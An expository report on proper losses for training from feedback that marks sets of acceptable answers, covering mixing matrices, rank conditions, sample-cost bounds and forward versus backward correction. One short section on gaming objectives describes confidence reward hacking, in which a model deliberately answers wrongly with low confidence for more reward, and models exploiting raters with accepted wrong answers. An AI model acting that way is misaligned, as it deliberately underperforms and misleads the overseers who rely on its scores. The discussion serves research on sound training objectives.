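# Proper training objectives when human feedback only marks sets of acceptable answers

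## Feedback as a set of answers, and objectives that reward true probabilities

Feedback for a machine learning system can name the right answer, but a teacher or paid annotator often says only which answers pass and which fail, or gives a grade that many answers could share. The training objective turns the system's output and this mark into a number, which is either a loss to minimize or a reward to maximize; one is the other with its sign changed. Statisticians call an objective proper if stating the true probabilities gives the best result on average. The theory of proper objectives developed largely around forecasting, where the outcome, such as whether it rains tomorrow, eventually becomes known. When a rater only marks sets of answers, the right answer may never become known.

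Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and a rater narrows them only to "A or B". The rater may be a person or an automatic checker. The answers the rater has not ruled out, here A and B, are the marked set. Suppose also that among all the questions the learner cannot tell apart from this one, the correct answer is A in 50% of cases, B in 30% and C in 20%, so the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The learner sees only the marked set for each question, not these probabilities or the correct answer.

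### How raters come to mark sets

Captioned photographs are the usual example. If a newspaper caption lists three people without matching names to faces, each face has three candidate names, one of them correct. Such sets of candidates are called partial labels. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011) studied them in *Learning from Partial Labels*. They also used television, where a screenplay lists who is in a scene but not which face belongs to whom. On 16 episodes of *Lost*, their method named characters with 6% error when choosing among 8 names and 13% among 32, so a model can learn a good deal from partial labels.

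A rater can also give a complementary label, which names one class that an item does *not* belong to. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) argued for collecting such labels because picking a wrong class is easier than finding the right one in a long list. Ruling out one class of K amounts to marking the other K − 1 as candidates, so a complementary label is the least informative kind of partial label. For the question above, "not C" and "A or B" leave the same candidates. *CLImage* (2023), a group of image datasets, contains complementary labels from real people. Crowd workers saw an image with four randomly drawn labels and were asked to pick any one that was wrong. Three workers saw each image, each with a fresh draw of four labels, which made it possible to study how people choose.

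Pass-or-fail feedback applies to a single proposed answer. Programmers get it from test suites, and developers of language models rely on it heavily. For example, a checker gives a model 1 if its answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is not. Ishida and colleagues describe a crowdsourcing version in which a worker sees one randomly chosen class and says whether the item belongs to it. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary one. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to a group of classes, such as "is it A or B?" If the classes are A, B and C, a yes to that question leaves {A, B} as the possible labels, as does a no to "is it C?"

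Su and colleagues argue that a learner should account for how a set of acceptable answers came about, as well as the set itself. In their setting, one random process of asking produces both the yeses and the noes, so a learner that treats them as unrelated kinds of data loses some of what it could learn about that process. A mixing matrix describes such a process in general, as a table of how likely the rater is to mark each set given each possible truth.

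A coarse label or grade also marks a set of answers. Cid-Sueiro's *Proper losses for learning from partial labels* mentions databases in which some items carry only a parent category. A cataloguer who writes "beetle" in a collection that distinguishes hundreds of species has marked the set of all beetles. Similarly, a B on an essay marks every numerical score in the B range.

### One truth, or several right answers

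"A or B" can mean two things. In the one-truth reading, exactly one answer is right and the rater has only ruled out C. This reading fits the caption, where a face belongs to one person. In the many-right reading, A and B are both right and either will do. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this: a theorem has many valid proofs, many programs meet the same specification, and a chess position may have several winning moves.

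Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, made much the same distinction for set-valued data in general. A set is *epistemic* when it describes someone's incomplete knowledge of a precise value, and *ontic* when the set is itself the value. His ontic example is the daily duration of sunshine, which one might reasonably record as an interval because an exact figure would not mean much. He complained that researchers had largely ignored the consequence for learning, which is that a model of ontic data should reproduce the sets, while a model of epistemic data should try to identify the true value in each set.

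The readings give the learner different targets. Under the one-truth reading, the target is the probability that each of the three answers is the truth, and these probabilities add up to 1. Under the many-right reading, each answer has its own probability of being acceptable, and these need not add up to 1. If A and B are always acceptable and C never is, the probabilities are 1, 1 and 0. A learner whose probabilities must add up to 1 might report one half each for A and B, and anyone who took these as probabilities of acceptability would conclude that A is unacceptable half the time. Often nobody wants a probability. Hanneke and colleagues ask the learner for one answer and count it a success if it belongs to the set of correct ones, which seems right for a mathematician who needs only one proof.

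Even a simple error count means different things depending on whether every marked answer is correct or only one is. Consider a loss of 1 when the learner's answer is outside the marked set and 0 when it is inside. Hanneke and colleagues assume that every marked answer is correct, so their average loss is the error rate. Cour and colleagues use the same loss but assume that only one marked answer is correct. Their average loss underestimates the error rate, because a wrong name that appears in the caption gets a loss of 0. For example, suppose there are three possible answers, and the rater always marks the true one and one of the other two, picked at random. If answer A is true half the time, a learner that always answers A has an error rate of 0.5. But A is in the marked set 75% of the time, because it is marked whenever it is true and in half of the remaining cases. The average loss is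 therefore 0.25, which would be the correct error rate only if every marked answer were acceptable.

Some data combine the two readings. *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification Under Inexact Supervision* (2025) covers data in which an item can have several correct labels and the marked set contains all of them, possibly along with some wrong ones. Every label outside the set is therefore wrong, so marking the candidates gives the same information as ruling out the rest, as it does when only one label is correct.

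### Losses for which the truth is the best report

The definitions are easiest to state for the case where the truth does come out. A learner reports probabilities q = (q_A, q_B, q_C), the true answer turns out to be y, and the learner suffers a loss ℓ(q, y). Its expected loss is the average over the possible truths, weighted by how probable they really are:

0.5 · ℓ(q, A) + 0.3 · ℓ(q, B) + 0.2 · ℓ(q, C).

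The loss is *proper* if, whatever the true probabilities p are, no report has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected loss. Strictness matters because a loss that is zero for every report is proper but provides no training signal.

Conventions differ between authors. Like this report, *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) uses penalties, which it presents as part of an imagined game between a decision-maker and Nature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use rewards, and trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses "proper" to mean strictly proper.

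Suppose a yes/no event, such as a program passing its tests, has a true probability of 0.7, and let r be the reported probability of a pass. The *Brier loss* is the squared difference between r and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so it is (1 − r)² after a pass and r² after a failure. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which rearranges to 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². This is lowest at r = 0.7, and any other report raises the expected loss by the square of its distance from 0.7.

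The *logarithmic loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome, so it is −ln r after a pass and −ln(1 − r) after a failure. Its expected value, −0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r), is smallest where 0.7/r = 0.3/(1 − r), which is again at r = 0.7.

A simpler loss is the gap between the report r and the outcome, which is 1 − r after a pass and r after a failure. This linear loss does not reward reporting the true probability. When the probability of a pass is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4r, which keeps falling until the report reaches 1. The expected losses for four reports are as follows.

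| Report r | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Neyman makes the same point with a weather forecaster whose reward is the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she believes in 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those probabilities and 0.7 by claiming that sun is certain. With the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the average reward would be 0.38 for reporting honestly and 0.5 for claiming that A is certain.

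With three answers, the usual Brier loss sums the squared gaps for all three, while the logarithmic loss still depends only on the probability given to the true answer. Counting both sides of a yes/no event would double the Brier figures in the table, but it would not change any comparison. An honest report of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an expected Brier loss of 0.62 and an expected logarithmic loss of about 1.03. If the report instead puts all the probability on A, the expected Brier loss is 1 and the expected logarithmic loss is infinite. Neyman recommends the logarithmic loss when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters, because it heavily penalizes a near-zero probability for the true answer.

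What the Brier and logarithmic losses have in common is a piece of geometry named after the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971. Write H(q) for the expected loss of a reporter who states q when q is the truth. For a proper loss H is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards like a hill. The loss for any report comes from the flat surface that touches the hill at that report (for a yes/no event, a tangent line): its height above the point where answer y is certain is the loss when y is the truth. In a formula, with e_y for the report that puts all its probability on y,

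ℓ(q, y) = H(q) + ∇H(q) · (e_y − q),

where ∇H(q) is the slope of the hill at q. Apart from technical conditions, a loss is proper exactly when it has this form for some concave H, and strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, with no straight stretches.

The Brier loss for a yes/no event is an example of this construction. Its concave curve is H(r) = r(1 − r), which has height 0.21 and slope −0.4 at r = 0.7. The tangent there reaches 0.09 at r = 1 and 0.49 at r = 0. These are the Brier losses for reporting 0.7, (1 − 0.7)² if the event happens and 0.7² if it doesn't. If someone reports q when the true probability is p, their expected loss is the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the lowest possible expected loss is H(p), which reporting p achieves. The linear loss also has a concave curve, 2r(1 − r), but its losses don't lie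 on the tangents. Replacing them with the tangent values corrects the linear loss and gives exactly twice the Brier loss, which is quadratic.

Savage's own theorem covered only scores with finite values. As *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) recounts, he deliberately excluded the logarithmic score because it becomes infinite when a report gives zero probability to what happens. Gneiting and Raftery's version includes it. Their version is stated for rewards rather than losses, so it uses convex functions instead of concave ones. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) lists these functions for a yes/no event as t² for the Brier score and t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) for the logarithmic score. It also warns that different proper scores quite often rank the same forecasters differently, which matters when using them to compare systems. Properness determines which report is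 best, but not how to rank reports that all differ from the true probabilities.

Properness matters for training even if the model has no beliefs and no motive to lie. Gneiting and Raftery note that a statistical model can be fitted by optimising its average score on data. If the score is strictly proper, the fitted parameters approach the true ones as the data grow, provided the model can express the truth. With human reporters, there is a further complication, because the definition of properness assumes that they care only about their average score. Under the Brier loss, a report of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, while a report of 0.7 gives a loss of either 0.09 or 0.49, so a cautious person may report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one they believe. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows how to correct for this in one family of risk-averse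 reporters. A score keeps them honest exactly when the payments, once converted into the reporter's utility, form an ordinary proper score.

People who use a system's probabilities usually ask first whether it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 70% of the cases to which it gives probability 0.7 turn out true. Calibration is a weaker requirement than giving the true probability for each case. If half of all programs pass with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, a system that always gives 0.7 is calibrated but cannot tell the programs apart, and its expected Brier loss is 0.21. A system that gives each program its true probability is also calibrated, and its expected loss is 0.17. The first system lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts. They hold that forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows. A strictly proper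 loss favours the sharper system without a separate term for sharpness.

All these losses take the true answer as an input, which a rater who says "A or B" does not supply. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021) uses a definition of properness that does not need it. The learner reports probabilities for the hidden true answer, and the loss depends only on that report and the rater's mark. The loss is proper if the true probabilities minimise its average over the marks that the rater produces, so whether a given loss is proper depends on the rater. Pass-or-fail feedback is easier in one respect, because "the rater accepts this answer" is a yes/no event that everyone can observe, and the Brier and logarithmic losses apply to it directly.

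### What it means to game an objective

A learner games an objective when it improves its score in a way the designer did not want. The simplest way is to misreport a probability, which the linear loss encourages and strict properness is meant to prevent. But a system that picks the answer as well as the probability can also choose a worse answer to protect its score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe this as confidence reward hacking, in which the model deliberately answers wrongly and states low confidence because doing so earns more reward than trying to answer correctly. A learner can also exploit the rater by finding wrong answers that the rater accepts. Its stated probability of acceptance may then be accurate, so a loss that scores only that probability would not penalize the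 learner for giving wrong answers.

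## When a score computed from sets can reward the true probabilities

When only one of the marked answers is right, the rater's habits determine whether a loss computed from the marked set rewards reporting the true probabilities. The theory is simplest if the designer of the loss knows these habits, though in practice designers often don't.

### From true probabilities to set frequencies

The mixing matrix, M, records these habits as probabilities. Cid-Sueiro gives it a row for each set the rater might mark and a column for each possible truth. Every column adds up to 1, because the rater marks some set whatever the truth is.

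The rater in the earlier error-count example adds one wrong answer to the true one, choosing among the wrong answers with equal probability. This rater has the following mixing matrix.

| Marked set | A is true | B is true | C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the set {A, B} appears in half of the cases where A is true and half of those where B is true, so its frequency is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. In the same way, {A, C} has a frequency of 0.35 and {B, C} of 0.25. For any rater, the frequency of a set S is

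f_S = Σ_y M_{S,y} p_y,

where the sum runs over the possible truths y. In matrix notation this is f = Mp: the set frequencies equal the mixing matrix times the true probabilities.

For the even-handed rater, this calculation also works in reverse. The set {B, C} appears in half of the cases where A is false and never when A is true. Its frequency is 0.25, so A is false in half of all cases, which gives it a probability of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The frequency of {A, C} gives B a probability of 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3, and the frequency of {A, B} gives C a probability of 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.2. With enough sets, we can therefore recover all three probabilities, even though a single set doesn't show which answer is correct.

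Cid-Sueiro uses the same notation for cases where raters mistakenly leave the true answer out of the marked set, and for cases where the matrix changes from one question to another.

Cid-Sueiro points out that counting the sets and solving for the probabilities becomes impractical when there are many answers. Twenty answers have more than a million possible sets, and the learner would need a good estimate of how often each one occurs. Small samples can also give impossible results. If 6 of the first 10 sets are {A, B}, the formula gives C a probability of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. With a suitable loss, the learner can skip the counting and adjust its reported probabilities to minimize its average loss.

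### A test for losses on sets

Let ℓ(q, S) be the loss for reporting probabilities q when the rater marks the set S. Cid-Sueiro calls the loss M-proper if reporting the true probabilities always minimizes the average loss over the sets that a rater with mixing matrix M produces.

To test a loss, imagine that A is certainly true and average the loss over the sets that the rater would then mark. Doing the same for B and C produces an ordinary loss, which takes the true answer as its input:

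ℓ̃(q, y) = Σ_S M_{S,y} ℓ(q, S).

For the even-handed rater, ℓ̃(q, A) is the average of ℓ(q, {A, B}) and ℓ(q, {A, C}). Cid-Sueiro proved that ℓ is M-proper exactly when ℓ̃ is proper, and strictly M-proper exactly when ℓ̃ is strictly proper.

The proof only changes the order of a sum. The learner's expected loss is the sum of ℓ(q, S) over all sets, weighted by their frequencies, and each frequency is itself a sum over the possible truths:

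Σ_S f_S ℓ(q, S) = Σ_S Σ_y M_{S,y} p_y ℓ(q, S) = Σ_y p_y ℓ̃(q, y).

The left side is the expected loss when the learner receives sets, and the right side is the expected loss under ℓ̃ when the learner receives true answers. The two sides are equal for every report, so the same reports minimize both.

A squared loss that splits credit equally among the marked answers fails this test. It treats {A, B} as the outcome (1/2, 1/2, 0) and measures the squared distance between the report and that target. Suppose A is certainly true. The even-handed rater then produces the targets (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) equally often. The report with the lowest average squared distance is their mean, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so the loss rewards reporting doubt even though the answer is certain. When the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best report is (0.375, 0.325, 0.3), which ranks the answers correctly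 but makes them look almost equally likely.

A loss that Cid-Sueiro gives as an example passes. It adds the ordinary losses for the two marked answers and subtracts the one for the unmarked answer:

ℓ(q, {A, B}) = ℓ(q, A) + ℓ(q, B) − ℓ(q, C).

If A is true, the rater marks {A, B} half the time and {A, C} the other half. The terms for B and C cancel in the average, leaving ℓ(q, A). With the Brier loss, reporting the true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives a loss of 0.18 when the set is {A, B}, 0.58 when it is {A, C} and 1.38 when it is {B, C}. The average weighted by set frequency is 0.62, the same expected loss as when the learner sees the true answers. Claiming that A is certain gives losses of 0, 0 and 4 on the same sets. Their weighted average is 1, which also equals the expected loss with true answers.

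The terms cancel only if the rater favors no wrong answer over another when adding answers to the set. If the rater preferred to add B when A was true, the terms for B and C would no longer cancel, and the same loss could reward a false report. Subtracting terms this way is a form of backward correction, which transforms the loss. Forward correction instead transforms the learner's prediction into a prediction about sets.

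### When no loss can recover the probabilities

Now consider a rater who marks {A, B} whenever the truth is A or B, and {C} whenever it is C. With true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rater marks {A, B} in 80% of cases and {C} in 20%. The probabilities (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) would give exactly the same frequencies. Under either, the expected loss of a report q is

0.8 · ℓ(q, {A, B}) + 0.2 · ℓ(q, {C}).

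The best reports are therefore the same in both cases. A strictly M-proper loss would need (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to be the only best report in the first case and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second, which is impossible. This holds for any formula for ℓ and any amount of data. With this rater, a loss can at most reward the correct total for A and B, 0.8, without rewarding any particular division of it.

The same argument applies whenever two different lists of true probabilities, p and p′, give the same set frequencies. Their difference, v = p − p′, is then nonzero and satisfies Mv = 0. Conversely, any nonzero v with Mv = 0 produces such a pair. Each column of M adds up to 1, so the entries of v must add up to 0. Adding a small enough multiple of v to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) therefore gives another valid list of probabilities with the same set frequencies.

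So a strictly M-proper loss can exist for all possible probabilities only if there is no such v. This means that the columns of M are linearly independent, or equivalently, that the rank of M equals the number of answers. The condition is also sufficient. When it holds, M has a left inverse, a matrix that turns set frequencies back into probabilities. Using the entries of that inverse to combine ordinary Brier losses, as in the subtraction example, gives a strictly M-proper loss.

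The rank condition requires the rater to use at least as many different sets as there are answers. If there are three answers and someone always asks the rater "is it A?", the only possible sets are {A} and {B, C}, so the condition fails. Choosing at random whether to ask about A, B or C fixes this, because the replies then produce six different sets whose frequencies determine all three probabilities.

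The rater must also use the sets differently for different truths. Cid-Sueiro mentions the extreme case of a rater whose choice has nothing to do with the truth, and dismisses it as being of no practical interest, but there are less obvious failures. Suppose the possible answers are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and the rater tosses a coin to decide whether to report the colour or the shape. There are four answers and four sets, and no two answers produce the same pattern of reports. But the rater says "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" equally often whether the items are half red circles and half blue squares, or half red squares and half blue circles. The reports show how common red items and circles are, but not how many of the red items are circles. So no column of M can be a weighted combination of the others, which is a stronger condition than the columns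 all being different.

How much the failure matters depends on what the learner has to do. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, measured a learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible action. They note that if two possible truths produce the same data and no single action is best for both, the worst-case regret stays above zero however much data there is. For example, the rater who marks {A, B} or {C} produces the same data under two different sets of probabilities. If the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best single answer is A, and answering B raises the error rate by 0.2. If they are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the best answer is B, and answering A raises the error rate by 0.6. A learner that has to allow for both minimizes its worst-case regret by answering A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, which gives a regret of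 0.15 in either case.

But if the two possibilities were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), A would be the best answer in both, and the ambiguity would not harm a learner that only has to choose an answer. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about the rank condition, which is enough to determine a classifier's average loss but stronger than necessary if one needs only that average. The ambiguity does harm a learner that must report the true probability of every answer, unless it already knows something about those probabilities.

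### Convex functions and limited beliefs

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, came to the partial-label problem from economics. They studied how to reward people, such as forecasters and bidders in auctions, for revealing private information truthfully. In these problems, the expected reward for any fixed report is a linear function of the private information, possibly plus a constant. Losses on sets have this property because the set frequencies are Mp, which is linear in p. Frongillo and Kash note that the rater's mark need not be a set and could be any observation whose probabilities depend linearly on the hidden truth.

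Their theorem is stated for rewards. Let R(q, p) be the expected reward for reporting q when the truth is p. Truthful reports are best exactly when there is a convex function G such that

R(q, p) = G(q) + g_q · (p − q),

where g_q is the slope of a flat surface that touches G at q and never rises above it. This is Savage's picture turned upside down, with rewards in place of losses, so an honest report of p earns G(p).

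When M has a left inverse, M⁺, the theorem gives a formula for losses on sets. With H = −G, so that H is concave as before, the loss is

ℓ(q, S) = H(q) + ∇H(q) · (M⁺e_S − q),

where e_S is a list with a 1 for the marked set and 0 for every other set. The only change from the ordinary formula is that M⁺e_S replaces e_y, which stood for the true answer. Cid-Sueiro, whose own theorem has the same form, calls this replacement a virtual label. For the even-handed rater, the virtual label for {A, B} is (1, 1, −1), for {A, C} it is (1, −1, 1), and for {B, C} it is (−1, 1, 1). None of these is a valid set of probabilities, but weighted by the set frequencies they average exactly (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The loss can therefore use them as if they were noisy observations of the truth.

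When the rank condition fails, the convex function G is constant along some directions. G(p) is the expected reward for an honest report, and it depends on p only through the set frequencies. For the rater who marks {A, B} or {C}, moving probability from A to B doesn't change those frequencies, so G doesn't change either. A surface that touches G at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) also touches it at (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), so a learner whose estimate is one of these points can report the other and get the same expected reward.

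Strictness only requires that the surface touch G at a single point among the possible beliefs. Suppose the learner knows from another source that B has a probability of 0.3, so it only has to divide the remaining 0.7 between A and C. If the rater marks {A, B} 80% of the time, A must have a probability of 0.5. The designer can apply the Brier loss to the learner's total for A and B, which makes the true probabilities the only best report consistent with what the learner knows. The graph of G is as flat as before, but the possible beliefs now form a line that crosses the flat direction.

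Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, used the stronger restriction that each question has one answer that a perfect classifier could predict with certainty. In their example there are three answers but only two possible marks, so the rank condition must fail. The rater gives the first mark 10% of the time if the answer is A, 50% if it is B and 90% if it is C. The frequency of the first mark therefore reveals the answer if it is certain, but if it may be uncertain, a frequency of 50% could mean either a certain B or an even chance of A or C. Under the assumption of certainty, it is enough for every answer to produce a different pattern of marks, so even the rater who reports a colour or a shape would be informative enough. The assumption doesn't hold in the running example, however, because questions that look identical to the learner have different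 answers.

Ruling out some beliefs can turn an existing proper score into a strictly proper one by removing the beliefs that tied with the truth. In the example of Wang and colleagues, a score that can't distinguish a certain B from an even chance of A or C becomes strict once the even chance is impossible. This is compatible with another result of Frongillo and Kash, who showed that ruling out beliefs creates no new proper scores if mixtures of the remaining beliefs still cover the ones that were ruled out. For example, assuming that people only hold beliefs in steps of 0.01 allows no new proper scores. Neither does assuming that they are always certain of one answer, because every set of probabilities is a mixture of the three certainties. Steps of 0.01 also would not help with the rater who marks {A, B} or {C}, since (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) would both still be allowed.

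Restrictions of this kind depend on accurate knowledge. If the learner assumes that B has a probability of 0.3 when the true probabilities are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), its best report is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The observed sets match that report perfectly, so this rater's feedback could never reveal the mistake.

### How many more labels a learner needs

Even when the rank condition holds, a set carries less information than an answer. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, estimated how much extra data is needed to make up for this. They treat partial labels, wrong labels and missing labels as different kinds of corruption, each with its own matrix, so that someone with a fixed budget can compare them. If the matrix is known and has a left inverse, the learner's error still shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n for n labels, but the corruption makes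 it larger by a constant factor.

Van Rooyen and Williamson bound this factor from below with a quantity they call Clarity. It is half the largest distance between two columns of the matrix, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Clarity ranges from 0 for marks unrelated to the truth to 1 for ordinary labels. For the even-handed rater, the columns for A and B differ by 1/2 in the row for {A, C} and by 1/2 in the row for {B, C}, so the Clarity is 1/2. Their lower bound on the error with n corrupted labels equals the bound with n × Clarity ordinary labels. By this measure, 1,000 sets from the even-handed rater are worth at most 500 ordinary labels.

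Clarity can overrate a rater because it uses the two truths that are easiest to tell apart. The rater who marks {A, B} or {C} has a Clarity of 1, since A and C never produce the same set, even though no amount of data would distinguish A from B.

Van Rooyen and Williamson give an upper bound on the error that is proportional to the largest possible corrected loss divided by √n. When the simple error count is corrected for the even-handed rater, an answer inside the marked set still has a loss of 0, but an answer outside it has a loss of 2 instead of 1. (This doubling also fixes the earlier example, where the average loss was only half the error rate.) Because the largest loss has doubled, the learner needs four times as many labels for the same bound.

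These bounds suggest that the learner needs between two and four times as many labels when it learns from the even-handed rater's sets. Van Rooyen and Williamson say they don't know whether such gaps come from their upper or lower bounds.

Both figures are about choosing good answers. Estimating the probabilities can take more data, and for this rater it is easy to calculate how much more. The estimate for A is 1 minus twice the frequency of {B, C}, so sampling error in that frequency doubles. The table compares the standard errors from 1,000 ordinary labels and from 1,000 sets, and shows how many sets provide as much precision as one ordinary label.

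| Answer | True probability | Standard error, ordinary labels | Standard error, sets | Sets per ordinary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 4.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 6.0 |

In general, an answer with probability p needs (1 + p)/p times as many sets as ordinary labels. An answer that is right 1% of the time needs 101 sets for each ordinary label. The even-handed rater adds wrong answers so often that a rare correct one is hard to notice among them.

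Van Rooyen and Williamson consider a rater who always includes the true answer and adds each wrong answer independently with probability σ. The Clarity is 1 − σ, so if σ is 0.9, each set is worth at most a tenth of an ordinary label. At σ = 1 the rater marks every answer and the rank condition fails. In an example from *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, the learner has two pools of unlabelled items and knows what share of each is positive. This example approaches failure in a similar way as those shares get closer. The error bound is inversely proportional to the difference between the shares, so halving the difference means the learner needs four times as many items for the same bound.

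A rater may also name the right answer in some cases and say nothing in the rest. If a fraction σ of items get a label regardless of their true answer, the Clarity is σ. Van Rooyen and Williamson conclude that unlabelled items don't help in general, and that the learner could discard them. Cid-Sueiro warns that discarding them can introduce bias, which happens when the rater is more likely to skip some answers than others. For example, if the rater skips half of the cases where A is true but none of the others, the remaining labels are 33% A, 40% B and 27% C, so B looks most likely even though A is.

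Under Van Rooyen and Williamson's lower bound, the best labels to buy are those with the most Clarity per dollar, which would mean buying the even-handed rater's sets if they cost less than half as much as ordinary labels. Under their upper bound, the best labels are those with the lowest price multiplied by the square of the largest corrected loss. For the error count, this means buying the sets if they cost less than a quarter as much as ordinary labels. If the buyer needs an accurate probability for C, the sets are worth buying only if they cost less than a sixth as much.

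## Correcting the score for a known rater: two constructions compared

A designer who knows the mixing matrix can turn an ordinary proper loss into a loss on sets in two ways. Backward correction combines the ordinary losses so that the effect of the rater's habits cancels out on average. Forward correction converts the learner's report into a forecast of which set the rater will mark, and scores that forecast. Under the rank condition, both reward reporting the true probabilities. They behave very differently on small samples, however, and forward correction usually trains better models.

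### Backward correction

Backward correction starts with the ordinary loss for each possible truth, ℓ(q, A), ℓ(q, B) and ℓ(q, C). It then weights these losses by the entries of a left inverse M⁺ in the column for the marked set, and adds them up:

ℓ_back(q, S) = Σ_y M⁺_{y,S} ℓ(q, y).

For the even-handed rater, the column for {A, B} is (1, 1, −1), which gives the subtraction loss from the previous section, ℓ(q, A) + ℓ(q, B) − ℓ(q, C). That loss averages back to the ordinary one, and so does the corrected loss for any other rater whose matrix has a left inverse. When y is true, the average corrected loss is

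Σ_S M_{S,y} Σ_z M⁺_{z,S} ℓ(q, z) = Σ_z (M⁺M)_{z,y} ℓ(q, z) = ℓ(q, y),

because M⁺M is the identity matrix. The corrected loss therefore passes Cid-Sueiro's test, and it is strictly proper for this rater if the ordinary loss is strictly proper.

*Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) collects formulas of this kind for fifteen sorts of weak label. For a complementary label, which rules out one of K classes, the corrected loss is the sum of all K losses minus K − 1 times the loss for the excluded class. This formula assumes the rater picks each wrong class equally often. With three classes, it gives the subtraction loss again. With ten, it adds the losses for the nine remaining classes and subtracts eight times the loss for the excluded class.

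Backward correction is also useful for measuring a finished model's accuracy. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) applies it to the error count. If a rater rules out one random wrong option per question, and a share s of the model's answers survive, the estimated accuracy is (K − 1)s − (K − 2). With four options and 90% of answers surviving, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

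### Forward correction

Forward correction multiplies the report by M. For the even-handed rater, the report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes a forecast of 0.40 for {A, B}, 0.35 for {A, C} and 0.25 for {B, C}. An ordinary proper loss φ then scores this forecast against the set the rater actually marks:

ℓ_fwd(q, S) = φ(Mq, S).

With the logarithmic loss, the three sets give losses of 0.92, 1.05 and 1.39.

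The sets occur with frequencies Mp, so if φ is strictly proper, the expected forward loss is lowest only when Mq = Mp. Under the rank condition, different lists of probabilities give different set frequencies, so q must equal p and the forward loss is strictly proper. If the rank condition fails, the forward loss is still proper, but several reports tie for best. Backward correction isn't available in that case because M has no left inverse.

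The forward logarithmic loss is minus the log-likelihood of the rater's marks, so minimizing it is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation with the true answer as a hidden variable. Expectation-maximization, a standard method for this, uses the current probabilities and the mixing matrix to divide the credit for each set among its members, trains on the divided credit as if it were a label, and repeats. For the even-handed rater and the report (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the set {A, B} gives A a credit of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B a credit of 0.375. Over all the sets, A's average credit is 0.40 × 0.625 + 0.35 × 0.714 = 0.5, so the method leaves the true probabilities unchanged. Splitting the credit equally, as in the squared loss that failed the test earlier, would pull the probabilities towards one another.

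### A loss with no floor

The minus sign in the backward loss causes trouble when the ordinary loss can become infinite. Suppose the rater marks {A, B} and the learner reports (0.5, 0.49, 0.01). With the logarithmic loss, the backward loss is

0.69 + 0.71 − 4.61 ≈ −3.2.

If the learner cuts C's probability to 0.001 and gives the difference to B, the loss falls to about −5.5. Each further tenfold cut lowers the loss by about 2.3, so the loss has no lower bound. The forward loss for the same set is −ln((q_A + q_B)/2), which is never below ln 2, about 0.69.

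The backward loss still penalizes this report on average. When the rater marks {A, C} or {B, C}, the loss is about 4.6, and with true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the expected loss is 1.48, compared with 1.03 for an honest report. But the learner incurs this penalty only if it sees those other sets on questions it treats alike. A large neural network can memorize its training examples and report something different for each one. If a photograph appears once in the training data with the set {A, B}, the network can lower its loss indefinitely by pushing C's probability for that photograph towards zero.

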